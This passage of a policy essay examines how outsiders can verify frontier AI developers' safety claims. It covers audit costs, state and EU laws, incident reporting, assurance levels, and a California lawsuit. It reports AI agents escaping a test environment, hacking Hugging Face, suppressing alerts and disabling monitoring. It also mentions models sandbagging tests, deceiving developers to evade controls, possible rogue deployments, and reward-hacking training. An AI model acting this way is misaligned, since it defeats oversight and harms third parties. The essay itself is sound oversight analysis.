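Reviews also take money and time, because reviewers charge fees, employees sit for interviews, and lawyers supervise what the company hands over. Some of these costs are the same for a small company as for a large one. Homewood and colleagues recommend that the company appoint one person to deal with the reviewers, involve its lawyers early, and carry out an internal review first so that the reviewers don't spend expensive hours finding obvious problems. A company could also start with a narrower review. Governments can exempt smaller companies, and Anthropic's 2026 proposal would apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research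 spending.

Ball estimates that financial audit fees average less than 0.10% of a public company's revenue. The figure is rough, because he got it with the help of OpenAI's Codex and a few web searches. At that rate, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would pay less than $10 million a year. Auditing a frontier developer might cost a larger share of revenue, because the standards are new and few people have the skills.

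Albergotti raises the broader concern that overseeing AI may be impossible or too expensive, and that laws on it go out of date almost immediately. Rapid change is a problem for auditors, but it affects published documents at least as much. A system card can be out of date soon after release, and an auditor who returns regularly can at least notice when that happens.

Employees may censor themselves when a reviewer arrives, especially if they think a candid answer could end up in court. A review that shows a company knew about a danger and did nothing can help establish negligence. Homewood and colleagues suggest anonymous surveys, private interviews, protection for whistleblowers and a clear explanation of what confidentiality agreements allow. But they also cite evidence that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not reported to senior management, and that people tend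 to do better work when they expect an audit.

False reassurance is the drawback of outside checks most relevant to the claim that published documents can replace them. Reviewers want to keep large clients, and may sell them other services, so they have reasons to be generous. In the table above, a reader who believes the auditor passes 20% of companies that broke their commitments will be 92% confident after a favourable report. If the auditor actually passes 70% of them, the reader should be only 76% confident. In that case, the audit leaves the reader more overconfident than the company's own statement would have. To reduce this risk, Homewood and colleagues recommend giving reviewers enough information, using more than one reviewer and choosing firms that don't sell the company anything else. Reviewers can also state in their reports which commitments were too vague to assess.

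Whether verification is worth these costs depends on how much it adds. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone can't produce well-calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how much each company deserves. They observe that careless developers can make the same safety claims as careful ones, much as in the Bayesian example, while spending less on safety, so the market may reward the wrong companies. A credible audit would let careful developers prove that they are more careful. Customers and insurers could also rely on the same result instead of each investigating the company.

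Brundage and colleagues expect non-public information to become more important. Developers may keep their most dangerous systems for internal use, and they may publish less about safeguards as criminals and governments learn to exploit the details. Models may also become harder to understand from their outputs, or may deliberately perform badly in tests. An auditor with inside access could see what developers withhold, but would still have some of the trouble outsiders have with a deceptive model.

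Outside scrutiny can make models safer as well as inform readers better. Before some releases, government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems that developers then fixed. Without that testing, even an accurate system card would have described a less safe model. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits will always cost something, however efficient, and that if audits remain voluntary, the developers most willing to undergo them will bear costs that their competitors avoid.

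## Legal duties and penalties behind the published documents

California's SB 53 was the first frontier AI safety law in the United States, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Large developers must write, publish and comply with a safety framework, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law in a database of AI laws. If a developer breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

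SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about whether it follows its framework. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A model would have to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It would also have to do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

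The ban on false statements exempts those that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith, but this exemption doesn't apply to the separate duty to follow the framework. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could argue that its claim of compliance was lawful because it had reasonably interpreted an ambiguous clause. If a court preferred the Midas Project's interpretation, OpenAI could still have broken the law by failing to apply the safeguards.

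The law has much less effect on what a framework promises. A large developer has to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the security of model weights and the use of third parties to assess risk, but it doesn't have to meet any particular standard on them. A developer that describes a weak approach has to follow only that approach. Promising more would expose it to more possible violations, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer "may" to "will" in its next framework.

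### Four sets of rules

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy much of the text of California's law. All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and their heaviest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The safety requirements of the EU's AI Act begin at a lower threshold, 10^25 operations, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for employees of AI companies.

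The EU's code of practice sets out steps a developer can take to comply with the AI Act. A company that declines to sign it, as Meta did, must show that it complies by other adequate means, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models.

The table shows the main duties of a large developer. The second column mostly concerns demonstrating compliance, the third ensuring it and the fourth verifying it.

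| Law | What the developer must write | What must be true | Who may check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | A framework, a report on each new model, summaries of risk from internal use, and incident reports | The company follows its framework and makes no materially false or misleading statement about it or about catastrophic risk | The attorney general, through an investigation | $1 million per violation |
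| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same, with a more detailed framework and a statement of who owns the company | The same | The attorney general, with a new state office that reviews incident reports | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California, plus a published audit report | The same | An independent auditor every year from 2028, and the attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
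| EU AI Act and code of practice | A framework, a Model Report and incident reports | The company meets the Act's safety duties, and what it tells the European Commission is correct and complete | Outside evaluators for most new models, and the Commission itself | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The ban on false statements makes a company's demonstration of compliance more credible but doesn't assign anyone to check it. SB 53 requires a developer to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model, but a developer that used none could comply by saying so.

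Whether a law covers a model can depend on how much computing power the developer used to train it, which outsiders can't directly observe. California's legislature recognised this difficulty and told the state's Department of Technology that, when recommending updates, it should prefer definitions that people other than the developer can verify.

Under New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a new office in the Department of Financial Services may consider additional reporting and publication requirements. The office can also fine a company $1,000 a day for operating without a current disclosure statement. The act doesn't require audits.

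The European Commission has the strongest powers of any public body in the table. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, it can demand documents from a developer and, if these aren't enough to assess compliance, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also request the source code. Article 101 allows fines for breaking the safety rules, refusing access or supplying misleading information. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $300 million. The Commission was due to start enforcing these rules in August 2026. It begins with documents, as the substitution claim recommends, but the company knows that an inspection could follow.

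The code also requires signatories to engage independent evaluators for each new frontier model, unless the model is at least as safe as an earlier one under the code's definition. It recommends giving the evaluators at least twenty business days before release. But their task is to evaluate the model, so they could do it well without learning whether the company had followed the rest of its framework.

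### What Illinois will audit

The Illinois audit has no equivalent in California or New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the delay until 2028 gives developers time to build their compliance programmes.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state Senate, requires the auditor to examine whether the developer complied with its duties on frameworks, model reports, summaries of internal risk and truthful statements. The auditor must have experience working with people who understand the safety of frontier models. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

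The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

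This arrangement would count as verification because the auditor could ask for evidence the company didn't select. But the audit would review only compliance, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The attorney general would also receive the redacted copy, so the official who enforces the law might not see the auditor's most important evidence.

The fine for failing to get the first audit could not exceed $1 million, even though Ball roughly estimates that an audit might cost a large developer several million dollars. Skipping the audit would also attract a great deal of suspicion, which may deter developers more than the fine.

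### Incident reports

The incident rules require companies to report some incidents they might prefer to keep private. California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give a developer 72 hours after it has good reason to believe that one has occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require disclosure to an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

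The three states define a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of model weights, tampering with them, and loss of control of a model count only if they cause death or injury. The only other incidents that count are harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it. A developer whose AI agents broke into another company's computers might therefore have no duty to report it if nobody was injured and the damage was modest.

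The EU code has broader reporting requirements. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights, and two days to report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure. They must also explain the root cause and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

Most of this information won't reach the public because all three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. California's Office of Emergency Services will send the legislature and the governor an anonymised summary each year starting in 2027, and New York's equivalent summaries start in 2028.

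A Californian developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. An investigator who obtained the original could check whether the company had removed trade secrets or just embarrassing information.

### Protection for whistleblowers

A developer's employees may know about a skipped test or an ignored warning long before outsiders do. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These employees are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe their information shows such a violation or danger, even if they turn out to be wrong. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager.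 The law also bans contracts that prevent such reports.

If an employee sues and shows that their report probably contributed to a punishment, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. A court can order the company to pay the employee's legal fees. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the employee monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. They do not have to share a report with an executive accused in it.

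Employees outside the safety teams have less protection. Kodama and Chen note that an older California law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a violation. Neither that law nor the protection for safety teams would cover an engineer in another department who reported a serious danger that broke no law. A developer can create such a danger while complying with an inadequate framework.

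The Illinois Senate's text includes the ban on retaliation and the anonymous channel, but not California's rule on the burden of proof. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. Signatories to the EU code promise not to retaliate against people who report systemic risks to the authorities. The EU's whistleblowing directive was due to start protecting employees with contracts under EU law in August 2026.

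### Whether California kept the "verify" in "trust but verify"

Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Governments that regulate AI too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. They argue that legislators can write better laws using what companies disclose under SB 53 and what officials find when they check those disclosures.

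The argument best supports starting with disclosure. Nobody in 2025 had an established method for auditing a frontier developer, and a detailed mandate might have forced companies to pay for reviews of little value. Ziosi and colleagues write that California will still need more capacity to evaluate AI, better information about serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

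Critics reply that California's law relies on trust in developers and leaves out most of the verification. SB 1047, the bill vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Advocates pushed for audits again, but neither California's law nor New York's kept the requirement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

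The text of SB 53 largely supports the critics. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and must review incident reports, but the act doesn't give it the power to inspect a company's records, test a model or order an audit. The attorney general can investigate and sue, but usually needs some reason for suspicion first. Officials therefore have no routine way to check whether a company has kept an ordinary promise when nothing has visibly gone wrong.

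Two California laws from 2026 begin to fill this gap. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for Independent Verification Organizations. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. The Transparency Coalition supports such measures and testified at hearings on both bills.

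As the coalition describes them, these laws regulate the people who check AI developers but don't require developers to give them access. It may be sensible to regulate auditors before requiring audits, because an audit mandate could do harm if anyone could call themselves an auditor. The register could also cause problems if the state defines "audit" too broadly. A university team that tests a public model and publishes criticism shouldn't need the state's permission.

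### The federal FRONTIER Act

A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would go further than any of the state laws. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, describes two levels of outside review in the bill. Large developers would undergo annual audits of whether they followed their frameworks. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their framework, if followed as written, was adequate to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level.

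None of the three state laws requires this kind of adequacy review. The penalty would also be much larger, at up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A 100-day violation could therefore cost $100 million, which is closer to the amount needed to deter a company that stands to gain tens of millions from an early release.

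Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, welcomed the bill but asked that it let the government push companies to fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, has argued that third-party audits aren't enough and that the government should review the most advanced models itself.

The bill's effect on state laws has caused the most trouble. The July version would have barred states from adding their own rules on how AI developers disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". If Congress had passed that version, Illinois's audits might never have begun.

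On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that would let stricter state laws remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

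The technology industry still wants uniform rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association argued at a debate on 1 December that conflicting state requirements are especially expensive for small businesses. That concern is weaker for frontier safety rules, because their heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

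The FRONTIER Act will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Its supporters will probably have to reintroduce it in the new House, where Democrats will have a majority.

### California v. OpenAI

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 gave California a reason to look beyond OpenAI's documents. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from their test environment and broken into Hugging Face. The models included GPT-5.6 and a more capable unreleased one, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

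SB 53 requires a model report only when a developer makes a model available to outsiders. OpenAI therefore didn't have to publish one about the unreleased model, but it did have to describe how it managed risks from internal use and send summaries of its assessments to the state.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September. At the beginning of October, he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Fifteen states also formed a coalition to demand answers (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California sued on 16 November.

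California alleges that OpenAI deceived the public. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state claims that OpenAI gave assurances that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, but the company ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping. The lawsuit alleges unfair competition and public nuisance under general laws that predate SB 53. Those laws don't require the state to show that a misleading statement concerned catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it.

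California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, IBTimes UK reports. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two named OpenAI organisations, the penalties would total only $400,000, though a court could count violations differently. The state has also asked the court to take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and to order changes in how OpenAI works.

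Bonta's office claims that nobody knows the full scope of the problem because OpenAI hasn't answered its "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to. It told the Associated Press that it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the breach, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from the company's instructions or goals.

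The allegations are untested, and no court has ruled on whether OpenAI deceived anyone or broke the law. The figure of 80 incidents came from OpenAI and refers to losses of control rather than confirmed attacks on other companies.

With a subpoena, the state can obtain evidence that the company would not have chosen to publish, so an investigation after an accident can verify what happened. But such an investigation starts late. Bonta announced the formal investigation more than a month after OpenAI disclosed the breach, and by November the state was still complaining about unanswered questions. Investigators also have to know what to ask for, which is difficult when the company has most of the relevant records and is the main source of the incident count.

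California wants the court to make OpenAI implement monitoring systems and secure testing environments. An outsider could have examined both before the tests began. An audit like the one Illinois will require might still have missed the weakness, because the auditor would check whether OpenAI had followed its framework, which might have contained few commitments about test environments. In an adequacy review, the reviewer would have been more likely to ask whether the environment could contain models this capable.

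The lawsuit could also make other developers more cautious about what they publish. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own reports that its internal agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company that had investigated or published less would have given the state less evidence. Regular outside checks would weaken the incentive to publish less, because an auditor could ask for the monitoring records even if the company had published nothing about them.

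## Audit reports and levels of assurance

From 2028, auditors in Illinois will have to state whether a developer has "substantially complied" with its safety duties. An auditor could reach that conclusion after three weeks of reading policies or after a year of comparing deployment logs with test records. To judge how far to rely on the conclusion, a reader has to know what the auditor examined, what they compared it with and how thoroughly they checked.

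### From a promise to an opinion

An audit starts with a scope, which lists the products, risks, dates and parts of the company the auditor will examine. The auditor also needs criteria, the standards the company has to meet, which determine what a pass means. For example, a company can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that the certification audit checks whether management processes exist, but not what the staff involved understand. Brundage and colleagues observe that frontier AI does not yet have agreed, detailed criteria. For now, auditors have to assemble them from laws, industry practice and the company's own promises.

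Most promises in a safety framework are too broad to test directly. Homewood and colleagues describe a way to break them down. The company, or a firm it hires, turns each promise into a concrete objective and lists the controls (policies, procedures or technical measures) that should achieve it. The reviewer then tests a random set of controls and records any deviations. The table uses invented controls to show how this method applies to the promise to test every model for biological risk before release.

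| Control | What the reviewer asks for | When the company passes |
|---|---|---|
| Software blocks any release that has no test record | The full deployment log for the year, taken directly from the system | Every release has an earlier test record |
| Only the head of safety can override the block | A list of all overrides, with the approvals | The head of safety approved each one in writing before the release |
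| Staff test the version that customers will get | Digital fingerprints of the tested and released versions | The fingerprints match in every sampled case |
| Staff report worrying results to a safety committee | All results above the warning level, and the committee's minutes | The committee discussed each result before the release |
| The people who score the test don't work for the product team | Names on the test records, an organisation chart and interviews | No scorer in the sample reported to a product manager |

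Pass-or-fail tests leave less room for argument than a general impression, but someone has to choose the right tests. A company that wrote its own list could leave out the fingerprint check and pass every other test while releasing versions it had never examined. Even passing a complete list would show only that the company had met its requirements, not that those requirements were adequate.

A manager's signed statement is relatively weak evidence because it mostly shows what the manager was willing to claim. A log that software produced automatically, before anyone expected an audit, is harder to fake, and a test that the auditor runs personally is usually stronger still.

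Auditors can rarely check everything, so they take samples. Suppose a company's monitoring system raised 10,000 alerts in a year, and an auditor picks 59 at random and finds that staff handled all of them properly. The auditor can be 95% confident that staff mishandled fewer than 5% of the alerts, but that could still mean almost 500 mishandled alerts. To lower the limit to 1%, the auditor would need a sample of 299 with none mishandled. Sampling therefore suits alerts better than releases, where a single failure could be a disaster.

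When something doesn't match, the auditor writes a finding, which usually records what should have happened, what did happen, why, and how much it matters. Suppose the deployment log shows 40 releases but the company has test records for only 39, because an engineer labelled the other a minor update. The company broke its promise, but the auditor might treat a single harmless slip as immaterial, meaning too small to affect a reader's decision. If engineers regularly used the label to bypass the block, the control would have failed. Brundage and colleagues note that people who assess AI have no agreed threshold for which changes to a system are material, so auditors will have to use a lot of judgement.

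The company should get a chance to correct factual errors in the draft. Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to document the company's objections and, where appropriate, include them in the final record, so readers can see how the auditor dealt with them.

The auditor's opinion comes last in the report. Financial auditors have standard forms for when they can't give a clean opinion. A qualified opinion means the accounts are sound except for a particular problem. An adverse opinion means the problems are so widespread that nobody should rely on the accounts. A disclaimer means the auditor couldn't get enough evidence to give an opinion. AI auditors will probably need disclaimers often, since developers have many reasons to withhold evidence. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors assume the worst when a company refuses access without an adequate reason.

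### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor collects enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely, and states positively that the company complied in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, often relying on questions to staff and a search for inconsistencies, and reports only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the company had failed to comply. The yearly audit of a listed company's accounts gives reasonable assurance, while a review of its half-year accounts typically gives limited assurance.

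Negative conclusions are easy to over-read. An auditor who barely looked could truthfully report finding no evidence that a model helps with cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues offer a better model in a sample conclusion that opens with "Within our three-week evaluation using API access", which tells the reader how little to infer from what follows. (API access means using the model through a software interface, as business customers do.)

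Even reasonable assurance is not a guarantee. The level of assurance describes how confident the auditor is in its conclusion, not how good the company's safeguards are, so an auditor could have very high assurance that the safeguards are terrible.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues adapted this idea to frontier AI in January 2026. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ in how much the auditor sees and how much the auditor still takes on trust. The last column gives the forecasts made at the time. Those for the top two levels assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

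| Level | Duration | Typical access | Main methods | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, with some safeguards on or off; some internal information; signed statements from the company | Private tests for dangerous abilities, some red teaming, document review, interviews with key staff | Achievable already |
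| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the internals of key systems; safety cases; samples of training logs; records of computing power, decisions and incidents | Repeating some of the company's tests, extensive red teaming, interviews across departments, checking that the audited models are the deployed ones | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous monitoring of models and computing power, review of major decisions as they happen | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
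| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice access to buildings and staff | Several independent audit teams, unannounced inspections, checks on the hardware itself, rewards for whistleblowers | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 auditor would almost certainly miss a dangerous model that a developer was training in secret, because at that level the auditor largely accepts the company's account of what exists. The auditor could still catch a glaring conflict between the company's policies and its other documents, or notice that an audited model readily writes working attack code.

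An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. They can catch carelessness, cherry-picked test results, and staff who ignore the official procedure in the areas the auditor samples. But they assume that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them, so they would probably miss the secret model too.

At AAL-3, the auditor tracks what the company's chips are doing, and a large secret training run would leave some chip use unaccounted for. To hide the run, the company would have to tamper with the monitoring or get several parties to collude. AAL-4 is meant to detect even that tampering or collusion, as well as much smaller secret runs. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China. A completely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in the cryptography that protects the logs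 could still defeat AAL-4.

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, at a very rough cost of $1 million or more per audit. They describe the levels as preliminary sketches. Each level combines time, access, method and the auditor's independence, which won't always increase together, so it is hard to say which level an auditor should assign to six months of work done entirely through an API.

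### Progress towards AAL-2

The forecast date for AAL-2 has passed, but no developer or auditor appears to have announced a completed audit at that level. The closest to one may be METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how they used those models. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on its own without human knowledge.

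This went well beyond AAL-1, where the auditor concentrates on a single system. But the assessment covered only four weeks and one kind of risk, while AAL-2 calls for a months-long engagement and a broader look at how the company works.

Repeated short reviews may narrow the gap, because returning evaluators learn where to look. METR lists a 12 March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, two weeks before it published the results of its attack on the company's monitoring systems. When METR (2026) reviewed part of another Anthropic risk report in May, it drew on non-public information from an earlier review. Still, several reviews with separate scopes don't add up to an opinion on the whole company. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators work inside developers continuously, with the same access as staff who do similar work, which would supply much of what these reviews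 lack.

### When an accurate audit misleads

An auditor can correctly assess everything they examine and still draw the wrong conclusion about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

The auditor may look at the wrong system, a problem called portfolio blindness. A developer might have an excellent public chatbot but also let its staff use a more capable model with fewer safeguards. An auditor who examined only the chatbot would report no problems. One of the models involved in the Hugging Face breach was unreleased, so an audit of OpenAI's public products would not have covered it.

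Configuration drift happens when a system changes after its audit. Suppose an auditor confirms that a filter blocks dangerous questions about biology. An engineer later loosens the filter because customers complain that it also blocks homework questions. The auditor's conclusion no longer holds, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

A system can also be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe. A model might refuse to plan an attack but answer each of twenty innocent-looking questions, and software could split the plan into those questions and combine the answers. Strong controls around a worrying model, on the other hand, can keep the risk low. Testing only the model would mislead the auditor in both cases.

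The last error is for an auditor to judge a company's security by its product. Customers may face strict logins, usage limits and monitoring for abuse, while the model's weights sit on a server that hundreds of employees can read. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without these safeguards. Brundage and colleagues say that at least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen.

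Their remedy is to audit the whole company, including its models, computing hardware and decision-making. This makes the audit less precise. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results vary more as evaluators move from a model to a system to several interacting agents. "It's a mess," she said. The problem is less serious for records of decisions, which don't change between readings, so auditors can widen an audit of governance more easily than an audit of behaviour.

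To address configuration drift, Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safeguard settings. If one of these changes materially, the certificate would lapse or go back for review.

### Six decisions in a compliance review

Homewood and colleagues break a review of whether a developer follows its framework into six decisions. They prefer the word "review" to "audit" because the standards are voluntary and the process is usually less formal. For each decision, they suggest a minimalist, an intermediate and a comprehensive approach.

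| Decision | Minimalist | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | One of the Big Four accounting firms | A Big Four firm with specialists in AI and other fields |
| What do they see? | Organisation charts, board minutes and public documents | Those, plus internal procedures, interviews, system logs and the models |
| How do they judge? | Against the framework's own wording | Against a detailed set of controls |
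| What do outsiders learn? | That a review took place | A published summary, with detailed results for governments and major customers |
| What happens after a failure? | No delay to any work | Certain work waits until the company complies in key areas |
| When? | Whenever the company likes | Every 12 months |

No single kind of reviewer has all the necessary skills. The Big Four accounting firms have long experience of compliance work and of handling secrets, but know little about frontier AI. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have the opposite strengths, so a joint team makes sense. Law firms are good at interviewing staff, and legal privilege can protect what they find. That protection may encourage a company to be candid with its reviewers, but it could also help the company hide damaging findings from everyone else.

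The evidence reviewers see matters more than who they are. An organisation chart can show that somebody is responsible for biological testing. Internal procedures show what that person is supposed to do, interviews can reveal what they actually do, and system logs let reviewers check what they were told in interviews. Each of these sources is more sensitive than the last, which is the main reason for a company to withhold them.

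A reviewer can't test most controls without logs and internal records. A reviewer with only the framework's wording would have to interpret each vague promise on their own. Homewood and colleagues consider grading each process on a five-step scale from "reactive" to "optimized". That could help a company improve, but they think it probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs.

The threat of a delayed release gives staff a strong reason to fix problems, but also a reason to rush the fixes and do them badly. A company that chooses when to review itself can wait until it expects to pass, and staff who know the date of an annual review can tidy up beforehand. Homewood and colleagues point out that tying a review to a major release makes this tidying useful, because it encourages good behaviour when the risk is greatest.

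They think leading developers could manage the minimalist or the intermediate approach in a first review. The minimalist version is a reasonable rehearsal, but it is almost worthless as evidence for the public. A company that chose it every time could truthfully announce an independent review by a famous accounting firm, and the public would not know whether it had passed.

### What developers mean by third-party assessment

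The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, sorts outside assessments of models into three functions:

- Confirmation examines the developer's own work. The outsider might repeat a test, review whether its design measures the right thing, or check whether the company's conclusion follows from the results.
- Robustness work applies different methods. The outsider brings their own tests, or attacks the safeguards as a criminal would.
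- Supplementation adds to the developer's own capacity. For example, a biosecurity expert might design a test that the company's staff lack the knowledge to design.

Each way of checking has limits. Repeating a biological test can expose a scoring error, but it requires nearly the same model version and the original instructions, and even then the model may answer differently each time. Reviewing the test's design could reveal that the questions measure knowledge of textbook microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon, but it won't catch a mistake in running the test. Reviewing the argument can catch a company that treats a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, but the reviewer mostly reads how safeguards are supposed to work and may not notice that one has stopped working. The results of a test attack depend heavily on the attackers' skill.

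Supplementation is useful, but it isn't a check on the developer. An expert who designed a test for the company is in a poor position to judge it independently. In a system card, "third-party assessment" could mean any of the three functions, and readers should find out which before giving the company credit.

None of these functions would establish whether a company tests all its models. The Forum says its report doesn't cover auditing more broadly or compliance with regulations. It also recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need, which limits leaks. But auditors often can't know what they need until they start looking, and Brundage and colleagues want them to be able to widen their scope during the audit.

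### Reading an audit report

The most useful part of an audit report is often the section on scope, especially the exclusions. Readers can check it for the systems and dates covered, who chose them, and what the auditor asked for and didn't get. Brundage and colleagues want every report to give reasons for its exclusions, including any denial of access.

The exact wording of a reviewer's conclusion also matters. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR wrote in its review, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." This is a serious criticism of the argument, but it doesn't mean the risk was high.

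Readers of a public version also need to know what was removed or changed. METR's Frontier Risk Report states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report says otherwise. METR also published the original and updated versions of its review of Anthropic's argument and explained the differences. If the company writes the public summary, the auditor should confirm that it is fair. Some reports are never made public. MINT Research reports that one evaluator tested a Gemini model in August 2026 and gave the results to Google in confidence, so the public learned that the method worked but not how the model scored.

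An audit report can be a mere demonstration of compliance. Suppose a company runs ten systems and one of them is badly controlled. An auditor who picked three at random would have a 30% chance of including the bad one. If the company picked the three, the chance could be zero. The auditor might be honest, skilled and thorough in both cases, and the two reports could be identical. The same problem arises when the company picks which files the auditor reviews.

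A single investigation can contain both verification and demonstration. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach, they agreed with OpenAI on a scope that excluded how training had produced the models' behaviour. That limit may have been sensible, since the investigators had only six days on site. They could examine what the agents did during the breach and publish their own account of it. For the training, readers have OpenAI's account, in which the company admits that a training run contributing to one of the models had reinforced complex forms of cheating. The admission is credible because it is embarrassing, but OpenAI chose the evidence for it.

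## Outside evaluators' access, pay and freedom to publish

An outside evaluator doesn't work for the developer but may still depend on it. Four questions help to show how much:

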